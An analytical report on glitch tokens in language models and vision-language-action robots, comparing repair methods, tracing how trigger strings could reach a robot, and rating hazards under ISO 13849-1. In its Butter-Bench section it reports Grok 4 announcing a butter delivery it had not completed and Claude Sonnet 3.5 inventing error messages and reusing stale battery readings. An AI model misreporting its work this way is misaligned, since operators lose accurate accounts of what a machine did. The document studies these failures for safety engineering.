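Repetition alone still flags 16,884 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, or 6.8 percent of its vocabulary. The count depends on the prompt and on what counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and counted 6,425 failures. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) used a slightly different prompt that started the answer for the model, and counted 4,743. Their exclusion of 229 untestable entries explains only a small part of the difference. Land and Bartolo tested 639 tokens in the base version of the same model and confirmed 20 as under-trained. They confirm a token only if it is almost impossible for the model to produce, whereas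 the other two studies count any wrong answer.

A rule of "no glitch tokens" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the tests. The three-test version is probably too broad for a safety rule, and Land and Bartolo's is probably too narrow, because a robot can make mistakes even when the right token's probability is well above 1 percent.

Tests on realistic tasks help decide between them. *GlitchPatch* sampled 2,000 flagged tokens from each of five models and put them into questions about a named thing, sentences to copy and unfinished computer programs. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens. Most flagged tokens can therefore cause trouble in use, but measuring how much of the trouble is due to the tokens themselves would require the same test on normal tokens.

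Flagged tokens are also rare in ordinary text. In four standard benchmarks, 1.9 percent of the questions contained one, but the share was 7.6 percent for the programming benchmark. An automated system that processes code, part numbers and database fields probably receives text more like the programming benchmark than like ordinary conversation.

### Single tokens and combinations

The largest vocabulary in these studies has 262,144 entries. Running three tests on each entry takes 786,432 queries, or about 13 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. Zhang and colleagues' workstation managed only about 3.6 queries a second, if each test took one query. A large developer could reach 1,000, so the time required is not a good reason to skip this test.

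Combinations are another matter. The same vocabulary has

$$262{,}144^2 \approx 68.7 \text{ billion}$$

ordered pairs. One query for each would take about 2.2 years at the same speed, and all three tests would take 6.5 years. A hundred times as much hardware would bring the single query per pair down to eight days. But it would still need about 5,700 years for sequences of three tokens.

Tokens that work alone don't always work together, so developers can't ignore combinations. The repair method GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token with a sequence of tokens that have each passed all three tests. Without a check on how neighbouring tokens performed together, the share of glitch tokens it fixed in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50 to 81.73 percent.

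Developers don't need to test every pair of tokens. The tokenizer never produces some pairs because it would merge the two tokens into one, and many others will never occur in a machine's input. A developer can test each token on its own and then sample combinations from the text that the machine is likely to receive. The remaining combinations go untested, so the model could still glitch on one of them even if every individual token passes.

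### Choosing or changing the vocabulary

The best time to deal with a glitch token is before training the model. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data, and processing text the same way for the tokenizer, the model's training and live use. They also suggest checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, when starting again would waste little work.

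Replacing the vocabulary of a trained model is the most expensive repair, because the whole network has adapted to the old tokens and the developer has to retrain most or all of it. No developer would do this to fix a few thousand rare strings, so it makes sense to save the improved vocabulary for the next model.

A low-effort compromise is to delete only the glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer splits each troublesome string into shorter pieces that the model knows. *GlitchPatch* tried this by removing the merge rules that create the glitch tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fixed 37 percent of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10 percent of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, it broke about 10,300 tokens and fixed only about 8,100.

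Deleting a glitch token's merge rule can break normal tokens, because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of short ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, the normal token "Infrastructure" is built from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the tests. Deleting the rules one level further down broke even more normal tokens.

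### Repairing the model from inside

Three methods leave the tokenizer unchanged and intervene in the network. GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, corrects the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. It first records which neurons are active for more than 99 percent of normal tokens and which are inactive for all of them. When a glitch token comes in, it strengthens the first group and weakens the second in layers fairly close to the output.

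This needs no retraining, but the program has to interrupt the network's calculations. In a simple version that Fan and colleagues tested, the model's output slowed from 66 tokens a second to 12. They also found that Yi-6B-Chat's score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 41 to 11 percent. The other four models lost much less or nothing, so the damage is hard to predict.

GlitchEdit, by Tang and colleagues, changes the glitch token's row in the embedding table by mixing it with the rows of one to ten normal neighbours, trying different proportions until the model behaves acceptably. The edit adds no computation at run time. The new row may resemble those of normal tokens without encoding the string's spelling, which could be why many tokens still fail afterwards. If a model uses the same table for input and output, the edit also changes the scores for output tokens.

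GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small set of trainable weights to some of the later layers. The technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$, the repaired model uses

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$ is only 4, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, also 4. The researchers train $A$ and $B$ on glitch tokens paired with correct answers and leave $W$ as it was. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. The additions come to less than 0.1 percent of the model's size.

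Fan and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, on the same examples. It lowered the average score on the mathematics problems from 31 to 25 percent, while the gated version scored almost the same as the original model. This is a good argument for applying a repair only to inputs that need it.

### Repairing the input

*GlitchPatch* goes further and leaves the whole network unchanged. It replaces the number of a glitch token with the numbers of normal tokens that spell exactly the same characters, so the model receives the same text in pieces it can handle. The paper's opening example is the string "fortawesome", which has its own token. A model asked about it described a game about building forts, but gave the relevant answer, an icon library, when the string was written with a space as "fort awesome".

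Most strings can be split in several ways, and no rule works for all of them. Splitting each glitch token into the two tokens it was merged from fixed only 38 to 44 percent of them in three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54 percent, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch therefore searches for a replacement for each token separately.

It considers sequences of normal tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary, as long as they add no more than eight tokens. A rough score, based on how often the pieces and neighbouring pairs fail simple tests, reduces these to eight candidates. Each candidate must pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test. The program then compares it with the original token on 12 more questions and computes its benefit:

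$$U = \frac{F}{12} - 2\,\frac{R}{P} - 0.02\,\frac{A}{8}$$

Here $F$ is the number of wrong answers that become right, $R$ the number of right answers that become wrong, $P$ the number of answers that were right with the original token, and $A$ the number of added tokens. Suppose the model got 4 of the 12 questions right with the original token. A replacement that corrects seven wrong answers, breaks none and adds two tokens scores 0.58. If it also breaks one of the four right answers, its score drops to 0.08, barely above the minimum of 0.05. The best candidate must pass four more questions, and if it fails any, the program keeps the original token.

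All of this happens before the model goes into use. After that, the software only looks up each incoming token in a list and swaps it if the list has a replacement.

The figures below are *GlitchPatch*'s own measurements for all four methods. The fix rates are averages over the ten models, which have about 1.58 million normal tokens in total.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation on eight A100s | Average slowdown |
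|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 0.80 to 4.80 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.39% | 182 | 1.60 to 9.80 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Added weights | 70.73% | 713 | 3.80 to 22.50 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 0 | 0.36 to 2.08 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch's preparation takes between 3 and 17 GPU-hours. Assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour, that costs between $6 and $33. The procedure starts from a finished list of glitch tokens, so these figures probably don't include testing the vocabulary to find them. Even so, the cost is trivial for a company that builds robots.

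### How far to trust the comparison

No experiment is needed to show that this method breaks zero tokens, because a prompt without a listed glitch token reaches the model unchanged and so gets the same answer. The advantage is small, since the other methods broke at most 713 of 1.58 million tokens.

The patch can also do harm, because a sentence with a repaired token is a new input for the model. In the benchmarks, 489 questions triggered a replacement. The replacements corrected five wrong answers and introduced two new errors. That is a good trade for a chatbot, but anyone putting the model in a machine would want to know what the two errors were.

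The fix rates are less certain. Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repairs 86.88 percent of glitch tokens, and Zhang and colleagues report 50.06 percent for GlitchProber. *GlitchPatch* reports lower rates from its reruns, 70.73 percent for GlitchCleaner and 24.63 percent for GlitchProber. The choice of models explains only part of the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues report a fix rate of 95 percent for GlitchCleaner, while *GlitchPatch* reports 68 percent.

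GlitchCleaner's average changed only slightly, to 68.3 percent, when *GlitchPatch* scored only repetition failures. Fan and colleagues also counted only those failures, which should be easier to repair, but that probably doesn't explain the difference in results. A more likely reason is that they trained the added weights with the same prompt they had used to find the glitch tokens. If they also scored the repair with that prompt, they tested the model on the exact question it had been trained on. *GlitchPatch* used a better design, with separate wordings for building its patch and for the final test.

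The rerun is also open to doubt. GlitchCleaner is designed to switch off when the input contains no known glitch token, so it should not break normal tokens any more than GlitchPatch does. The 713 broken tokens suggest that the rerun used a version that differed from the original. GlitchPatch's developers, several of whom also developed GlitchEdit, have an interest in the outcome. Their paper is a preprint, and they plan to release the code only on publication, so nobody else has been able to check the results.

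I expect the ranking to be more reliable than the exact numbers. Repairing the input is simpler, cheaper and easier to reverse than the alternatives, whether the true fix rate is 85 or 75 percent.

### What remained in Qwen3.8-27B

The three tests flagged 29,451 of the 248,320 entries in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary. The patch fixed 25,770 of these and left 3,681, or 1.5 percent of the vocabulary.

Of the remaining tokens, 1,473 have no alternative tokenization. Most are single bytes or very short units that the tokenizer can't split further. Retokenizing the input can't fix these tokens, so a developer would have to edit the model or keep those characters out of its input.

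The other 2,208 tokens have at least one alternative. For about 1,650 of them, the best replacement helped too little to reach the minimum score. Lowering the minimum to zero raised the fix rate from 87.50 to 90.23 percent but also allowed replacements that broke some answers. About 500 more tokens received a replacement that passed every check during preparation but failed the final test. The remaining few dozen either failed all the questions with the original token, which left nothing to compare, or failed the last four questions.

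The repair seemed to work on those 500, and only a fresh set of questions showed that it hadn't. A developer who measures the fix rate with the same questions that guided the repair will overstate it.

### Repairs after fine-tuning

Robot makers routinely fine-tune a model, training it further on examples from their own machines and tasks. This changes the weights, and *GlitchPatch* warns that its list of replacements is valid only for one tokenizer and one set of weights.

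The program chose each replacement because a particular model responded well to it. After fine-tuning, those replacements may no longer work, and a token that used to pass may start to fail and have no replacement on the list. The old patch will still run because the tokenizer and its token numbers haven't changed, so nothing in the software would show that the patch is out of date.

The integrator therefore has to retest the vocabulary and rebuild the patch before putting each new version into a machine. Rebuilding takes at most about two hours on eight A100s for models of the sizes in the study. Assigning responsibility is harder, because the original developer may have done everything right and only the integrator has the new weights.

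Tests that require a model to repeat, spell or count something don't work on a VLA that outputs only motions. Its maker would have to test the model before training it to output only motions, or find a test based on movement.

### Can careful tokenization avoid glitches entirely?

MiguelDev seems right that matched training data reduces glitch tokens. The ten failures in GPT-NeoX, which has matched training data, make up only 0.02 percent of its vocabulary. Better training may also help. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in a later one, and they attribute the drop to larger and broader training data.

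Accidental tokens get into a vocabulary even when developers work openly and can trace every token to its source. Land and Bartolo found that a single document in the tokenizer data of StarCoder2, a model for programming, had produced several long tokens of run-together filler text. They suggest limiting how much one document can contribute to the counts used to build the vocabulary. OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4o also introduced new under-trained tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

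Leaving out rare entries can cause a different failure. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks one of the bytes used in standard text encoding. If that byte appears in the input, the tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-document marker, which could make the model treat whatever follows as unrelated text. A model that reads raw bytes needs no learned vocabulary of word fragments, but it normally runs more slowly, and few developers had chosen this design when Land and Bartolo wrote.

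A developer can still meet a demanding version of the narrow requirement by testing every entry with published prompts, repairing the failures and blocking the strings it can't repair. For Qwen3.8-27B, this would mean blocking up to 3,681 entries, many of which failed only at spelling or counting. The machine would no longer be able to read some rare characters, but a warehouse robot could probably do without them.

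## Testing what a glitch does in a robot or an automated process

A glitch token that remains after testing and repair can affect a machine only if the string reaches the model as that token and the model's faulty output then reaches a motor or another program. Both depend on how the integrator built the system.

### How a trigger reaches the model

Robots receive more text than their users might expect. The office robot that Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues tested in *Butter-Bench* (2025) received Slack messages from staff, battery readings and error reports from its docking software, as well as photographs. In a warehouse, an order system would add product names, part numbers and database fields. These additions are probably the most likely to contain a glitch token, because byte-pair encoding tends to make tokens from strings that recur in exactly the same form.

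Glitch tokens are less likely to reach the model through speech, because few people say "fortawesome" to a robot and speech recognisers tend to write down common words. If someone did say it, the recogniser might well write "fort awesome", the spelling that the model in *GlitchPatch*'s example understood.

Other software can pass on a failure as well as a trigger. *GlitchPatch* warns that one misread string can cause errors throughout a workflow if the output goes to a search system or runs as code. Suppose one model summarises an order and gets the product's name wrong. The next model receives an ordinary word, so a filter that checks its input for glitch tokens would find nothing.

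Signs and labels are the most complicated route, because many models that accept images never tokenize the text in them. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-weight VLA that works this way. Its vision encoder cuts a photograph into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and a small network then converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. If "fortawesome" appears on a box, the model receives it as a few image patches and doesn't use the embedding-table row for "fortawesome".

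That row comes into use only if something transcribes the label. A separate text-recognition program would do this directly, but the model can too. In one Butter-Bench run, GPT-5 photographed three packages and saved a description that quoted a sticker about chilling perishables. If a label contained an under-trained string, the model would probably write it in several ordinary tokens, since it almost never produces the single token. But if the software stores that description as plain text and includes it in the next request, the tokenizer will merge the pieces into the glitch token, so the robot could read the label without trouble and glitch one step later.

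### Which outputs the software rejects

When a model works by calling tools, the software can check that each command exists and has the right kind of arguments. Such a check would reject an instruction to drive "dragon" metres, but it would accept one to drive two metres even if there were a staircase one metre ahead.

Some systems let the model write a short program instead of choosing one command at a time. *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which such programs fail. Syntax errors, such as a wrong variable name, can stop the program from compiling. Runtime errors, such as a misunderstood function, appear only while the program runs, when the robot may already be holding something. A correct program can also fail because it relies on a false assumption about the world. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action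 Models* (2025) gives the example of grasping code that assumes every surface is dry and flat.

A pretrained walking policy leaves less to check, because it takes only a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. Any three numbers within the limits are a valid command.

With a VLA, there may be no invalid output to reject. RT-2 is a VLA from Google DeepMind that can also answer questions in ordinary language. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) explain in *RT-2* that when the model controls a robot, the software lets it choose only from tokens that stand for motions. This is sensible because a robot can't execute a sentence, but it also hides the clearest symptom of a glitch. If the model gave 99.9 percent of its probability to words about dragons, the software would discard those words and pick a movement from the remaining 0.1 percent.

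### How rare tokens became motion commands

RT-2 describes each movement of an arm with eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, one sets the gripper and one indicates whether the task is over. Each number except the last can take 256 values, so Brohan and colleagues needed 256 tokens to represent them. PaLI-X, one of the two models they started from, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E, the other, did not, so they overwrote its 256 least frequently used tokens.

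OpenVLA had the same problem. It is built on Llama 2, whose tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens, so it overwrites the last 256 entries in the vocabulary, which are also the least used. OpenVLA needs seven numbers per step because it leaves out the signal that the task is over.

This sounds like a bad idea, since the least used tokens are the ones most likely to be under-trained. But training on robot data should fix them. When token $i$ is the correct next motion, $y_i$ in the gradient $(p_i-y_i)h$ is 1, so each step moves the token's output row by

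$$\eta\,(1-p_i)\,h,$$

which is towards the network's internal vector $h$ instead of away from it. The model also receives each motion token as input when it predicts the next one, so the input row gets a training signal too. OpenVLA went through 970,000 robot episodes 27 times. If an episode had only 50 steps, that would come to about 9 billion motion tokens, or 36 million for each of the 256 entries on average. Extreme motions are rarer than gentle ones, but even their tokens should get plenty of training.

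Training on robot data repairs the tokens that the model uses for motions but leaves most glitch tokens in its instructions as they were. OpenVLA's training scores only the motion tokens, so the input row of any other token gets a training signal only if that token appears in an instruction. A string like "fortawesome" is unlikely to occur in recordings of robots moving kitchenware. RT-2's developers mixed robot data with images and text from the web, which provides training for more words, but not for a string that appears in neither source.

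OpenVLA's encoding also limits the damage from any single token. The 256 values cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the motions in the training data, so no token can command an unusually large step. However, the model produces about six steps a second on a consumer graphics card, and a series of normal steps in the wrong direction can still take the arm somewhere it shouldn't be.

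If a glitch picked one of the 256 values at random, it would land within five of the right one about 4 percent of the time. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) uses the same tolerance to score a version of OpenVLA further trained on more varied, machine-written instructions. It reports slightly fewer exact matches with recorded motions but significantly more predictions within five values. Varied instructions may therefore make a VLA's movements less erratic, although this comparison used recordings rather than a moving robot.

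Newer designs encode motion differently. π0-FAST compresses a short stretch of movement into a variable number of tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 (*SCALE*, 2026). It first converts the movement into frequencies, so one wrong token can distort the whole stretch instead of one number in one step. It then applies byte-pair encoding, which could in principle produce rarely used motion tokens.

*SA-VLA* (2026) distinguishes models that turn tokens into motions from models that produce motions with a separate network, called an action expert. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has an action expert that outputs continuous values, although *ActionCodec* (2026) points out that motion tokens are still central to its training. A later version of OpenVLA also switched to continuous values, according to *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025). When these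 models run, they have no motion tokens that could be faulty, but their instructions still pass through a tokenizer, and whatever the action expert outputs is still a movement.

### The robot that could not dock

Butter-Bench tests the planner arrangement on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in Andon Labs' office. In each round, the language model receives the latest information and picks one action, such as driving a set distance, rotating, taking a photograph or going to a point on a map. The robot's own software handles the steering. Six tasks cover parts of an office delivery, including finding packages, working out which one contains butter and waiting until the recipient has picked it up. Six models each tried every task five times, and three people controlled the same robot through a web page for comparison.

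The people completed 95 percent of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40 percent), and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 11. That is too few attempts to rank the models reliably, but the gap between the models and the people is too large to be chance. All of these models are at least a year old.

Most of the failures behind the 60 percent rate were ordinary mistakes in reading maps or understanding people, not glitches. Grok 4, for instance, announced that it had delivered the butter and returned to its dock six seconds later without waiting for anyone to take it. One response came closer to a glitch. Given the ordinary request to "pass the butter", Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a line from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* and replied with the cartoon robot's "What is my purpose?" instead of doing the task, so the robot stayed where it was.

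The best-known failure happened earlier, while Sharrock and colleagues were still developing the test. The robot's battery was running low, its charging dock malfunctioned, and the software kept sending Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same instruction to dock again. The model's first replies sensibly recommended that somebody check the dock. By about the twentieth, it was in what Sharrock and colleagues call a "doom spiral", producing pages of invented error messages, then a therapy report and a musical about docking.

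Very little happened physically. The log records failed docking attempts and a battery at 19 percent, and the robot stayed off its charger. The voltage and current in the text are the same from the second reply through the musical, so the model was probably copying old readings instead of checking the battery again. That could matter more than the strange prose, because a planner that no longer takes in new information can't respond when its situation changes.

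Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the spiral in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt but went little further. This is mildly reassuring, but the spiral appeared by accident in one model and may need circumstances that nobody has recreated.

The more dangerous events involved valid commands. One model drove the robot down stairs because nobody had told it that the robot had wheels. In another case, the model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove over the edge. Anyone checking the logs for danger would have flagged the musical rather than a short command to move forward.

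### Results for different connections

In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), Anthropic researchers and a colleague gave twelve language models control of simulated and real robots, varying how much of the work the model had to do itself. The composite score across most of the tests ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, but how the model was connected to the robot made as much difference as the choice of model.

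| What the language model controls | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joints, directly or through code it writes | Make a simulated humanoid stand up | No model succeeded |
| Each movement of an arm's hand | Household tasks with a simulated arm | Best model completed 5.5% |
| Speed and direction, with a pretrained walking policy | Eleven navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot | Best score 54 out of 100 |
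| A VLA, whose movements it can accept or change | Household tasks with a simulated arm | Better than controlling the arm alone, worse than the VLA alone |

The results in the last row show how a faulty supervisor could make a robot perform worse. On familiar tasks, every language model lowered the VLA's success rate by changing movements that would have worked. The strongest models did help on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone. An integrator who adds a supervisor to catch a VLA's mistakes therefore adds a second model that can glitch.

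Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models produced between 0.2 and 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model worked, because otherwise the robot would have fallen before the next command arrived. Outside a simulator, a legged robot controlled by a language model needs a separate policy for balance.

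Even with such a policy, the robot can walk a long way on an outdated command. At 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 1.25 to 2.5 metres between commands. With high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn and sometimes up to three minutes. At that speed, a robot that kept following its last command for a minute would walk 30 metres. The software can't assume that 30 seconds without a command is a fault, because a model stuck in a repetition loop looks the same from outside as one that is reasoning for a long time.

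Berman and colleagues also caused looping by accident. They deleted most of the earlier exchanges in a task to test how much a model relies on its memory of the task. When they deleted the first exchange too, models stopped following basic conventions and began to loop, so the researchers kept the first ten exchanges in every run. An integrator who shortens a robot's history to save money could cause the same failure without changing the model.

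One of the eleven navigation tasks tests whether a model can notice and compensate for corrupted commands. The robot has to patrol four points while the test software adds a growing error to its movements. The error resembles a glitch between the language model and the motors. The score of 54 averages this task with ten others, so it is little evidence of how often a model would notice such a fault. Replacing the robot's forward view with one from a camera behind and above it helped some models, which suggests that they had trouble keeping track of where the robot was.

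Trials on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, produced two near-accidents. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at it until someone stopped the robot. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. As in Butter-Bench, the models made these mistakes while still working on their tasks. A glitch that produced the same valid commands would have had the same effect.

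### VLAs given altered instructions

The closest evidence on glitching VLAs comes from tests in which researchers changed the instructions and measured what the robot did. Most of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm.

*Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that people had reworded and, separately, instructions with irrelevant phrases added, such as a remark about gloomy weather. Each LIBERO result averages 150 attempts. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the nouns with random ones or swapped the whole instruction for an unrelated sentence, and counted a run as successful if the robot still carried out the original task. The OpenVLA and π0 figures below are from the first paper, and the others are from the second. GR00T N1.7 is a VLA from Nvidia.

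| Model | Group of tasks | Change to the instruction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | One extra word | 77.5% | 67.6% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | Rewording by people | 77.5% | 58.2% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | Irrelevant phrase of 7 to 10 words | 77.5% | 18.9% |
| π0 | Goal | Irrelevant phrase of 7 to 10 words | 91.5% | 44.8% |
| π0.5 | Goal | Random nouns | 98.0% | 81.5% |
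| π0.5 | Goal | Unrelated sentence | 98.0% | 11.7% |
| π0.5 | Object | Unrelated sentence | 98.2% | 64.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Goal | Unrelated sentence | 97.5% | 4.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Object | Unrelated sentence | 98.5% | 52.8% |

The ten Goal tasks all start from the same objects in the same places, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. A robot that carried out one of the ten at random would succeed about 10 percent of the time, close to π0.5's 11.7 percent. In the Object tasks, each scene has its own usual target, so the robot can often identify the task from what it sees. That is how π0.5 could complete 64.9 percent of them with an unrelated instruction.

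Jiang and colleagues then asked for a different object that was in view and within reach. In real scenes, π0.5 completed the task with the old object in 74.2 percent of runs and with the requested one in 5.8 percent. For GR00T N1.7 the figures were 90.8 and 3.3 percent. The researchers could accurately read the requested object from the network's internal activity, but this information seldom determined which object the arm picked up.

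If a robot arm does the same job all day, a glitch token in its instruction may change nothing, because the arm will do its usual task anyway. But when an instruction is meant to change that task, for example because a box is too heavy to lift safely, the arm may still do the usual task even if every token works properly.

Altered instructions can also produce behaviour that looks much more like a glitch, even when every word in them is ordinary. Moskalenko and colleagues told a simulated household robot to find a lid and move it to a table, and added that there was an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa, then wandered around picking up a box, a toy brick, a strawberry, a toy aeroplane and a spoon. In another run, π0 picked up a cup when it should have turned on a stove.

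Using a small language model to clean up instructions beforehand helped mainly with random remarks, and the model struggled when the irrelevant phrase resembled a command. Such a filter also has its own tokenizer, so it could fail on the string it should remove. Moskalenko and colleagues left out typing errors and stray characters because they expect simpler software to correct them. But a spelling checker would not solve the problem of glitch tokens, because a product name that triggers a glitch may be spelled correctly.

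Older systems had similar weaknesses. Wu and colleagues, in their robotics study, found that small changes to the wording or the camera's view reduced success by 22.2 percent in one system and 14.6 percent in another. They also analyse how one mistake can lead to more. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and the chance of a first mistake at each step is $\delta$. In the worst case, that mistake puts the robot in a situation it never met in training, and every step after it is wrong too. Their formula then amounts to

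$$E=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\delta)^k\,\delta\,(T-k).$$

They describe the result as a probability, but $E$ can exceed 1, so it makes more sense as the expected number of wrong steps. With 100 steps and a 0.1 percent chance of a first mistake at each, $E$ is about 5. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, it would be 0.1. So a glitch that lasts one step can ruin a long task if the robot can't get back to a familiar situation.

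### One label under three connections

Suppose a delivery robot picks up a parcel addressed to "fortawesome, Unit 4", and its language model mistakes the token "fortawesome" for the name of a game about building forts, as in *GlitchPatch*'s example.

If the model is a planner that calls tools, a text-recognition program might read the label and pass the text to it. The model could then search the building's directory for a games shop. If there is none, the search fails and the robot can ask for help. If there is one at Unit 9, the model sends a valid command to go there, the navigation software plans a safe route, and the parcel arrives at the wrong door. If the model produced pages of nonsense instead, the software would reject them and the robot would wait where it was, perhaps in a doorway.

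If the model steers a pretrained walking policy, it might read the label while the robot is already moving. A wrong guess about the address would again send the robot to the wrong place. A loop would be worse, because the model would stop sending new speeds and directions. The robot would then either stop or keep walking down the corridor, depending on its software. The integrator also can't assume that a walking policy avoids obstacles, as the incident with the bin shows.

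If a VLA controls the robot, the label alone probably won't cause this glitch, because the camera image never passes through the tokenizer. The trigger would have to be in the instruction, for example if the order system wrote "pick up the box marked fortawesome". The arm might then pick up the box it usually picks up, or reach for something else. Either way, the software would receive a series of ordinary movements, with nothing to cause a rejection.

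So the VLA is the least exposed to a trigger on a label, but the hardest to check once a trigger gets in. Many companies combine the arrangements, though. According to Sharrock and colleagues, Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model for planning and a VLA for movement. In such a robot, the planner could read the label and copy the trigger into the VLA's instruction. The trigger would then pass through two tokenizers, and a developer who had tested only one of the models would miss any glitch in the other.

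### A test with glitch tokens

There appears to be no published test of glitch tokens on a robot or a VLA. OpenVLA would be a good place to start because anyone can download it and researchers have already searched the vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model it is built on, for glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts containing Llama 2's glitch tokens with an equal number containing normal ones, and found that the network's internal activity was much more scattered for the glitch tokens. They used the chat version of Llama 2, so a tester should repeat the search on the version OpenVLA was built on, as it was before robot training, and leave out the 256 vocabulary entries that now stand for motions.

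The test should give the robot the same scenes with four versions of each instruction:

1. the original wording
2. the original with a normal but uncommon word added, such as the name on a box
3. the same instruction with a glitch token in place of that word
4. the same instruction with the glitch token's characters split into ordinary tokens

The last two differ only in how the same characters are split, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the token. Comparing the second with the first would show how much harm any unfamiliar word does. Without that comparison, a tester might blame glitch tokens for a weakness that Moskalenko and colleagues found with ordinary words.

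As well as success rates, the tester should record how far the arm strays from its normal path, how hard it touches things and whether it comes to a stop. It would also be useful to record how much probability the model gives to tokens that don't stand for motions, before the software discards them. If that share rises sharply when a glitch token is present, a robot could use the rise as a warning.

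Detecting a drop in the success rate from 85 to 80 percent would take about 900 runs per version, or 3,600 in all, by the usual standards of statistical testing. The runs should cover many different tokens, since testing one token would show only that token's effect. At 200 steps per run and six steps a second, the model would need about 33 hours on one graphics card to complete all the runs, plus time for the simulator. Moskalenko and colleagues consider it unsafe to study deviant behaviour on real robots, so the simulation should come first. Researchers could then repeat the worst cases on a real arm behind a barrier.

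To test a planner, one could put the same strings into product names and database fields, then count how many commands the software rejects, how many valid but wrong commands it carries out, and how often no command arrives. If glitch tokens turned out to be no worse than other unfamiliar words, a robot maker would do better to spend its money on training with varied instructions than on repairing the vocabulary.

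## Judging the harm a glitch could do in public

The same stray movement can be harmless in an empty room and serious next to a child, so a robot test shows little about danger unless someone considers the setting. Safety engineers account for the setting by rating each hazard before deciding how to protect people from it. They consider how bad the injury could be, how often people are within reach, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way.

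### How engineers rate a hazard

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related controls of machines, includes a method for rating risk from a (low) to e (high). *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains the three choices involved. The first is whether an injury would be slight (normally reversible) or serious (irreversible or fatal). The second is whether exposure to the hazard is rare and short, or frequent or long. The third is whether people can avoid the harm under certain conditions or can scarcely avoid it.

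The standard combines these choices in a branching diagram, but simple counting gives the same result. The level starts at a and rises by two if the injury could be serious, by one if exposure is frequent or long, and by one if people can scarcely avoid the harm. A hazard with the worse answer on all three reaches level e.

The level applies to a safety function, such as a speed limit or emergency stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. At level e, that function must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. A language model gets a level only if the machine relies on it for protection. Even then, the standard would give little guidance, since its software section has no specific requirements for AI, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers.

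Whether a person can avoid the harm depends on five factors. Any one of three can be enough to make it unavoidable: the danger arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or people can't perceive the danger. The other two, untrained users and complicated operation, count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. When a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model glitches, the danger can be hard to perceive, because a bystander may see nothing wrong until the arm moves the wrong way.

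Likelihood has a limited effect on the required level. DGUV explains that the 2023 edition generally assumes a 100 percent probability that the hazardous event will occur. A designer who can justify a low probability in writing may reduce the required level by one. Arguing that glitches are rare could therefore lower it by one level at most, and the designer would have to show that the dangerous movement is unlikely whatever causes it. Removing every glitch token would not show this, because a model can also send a robot down the stairs by an ordinary mistake.

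The same assumption weakens the case for requiring developers to eliminate glitch modes before release. An engineer who follows the standard assumes that the dangerous movement will happen and works out how reliable the protection against it must be.

### Four settings for the same glitch

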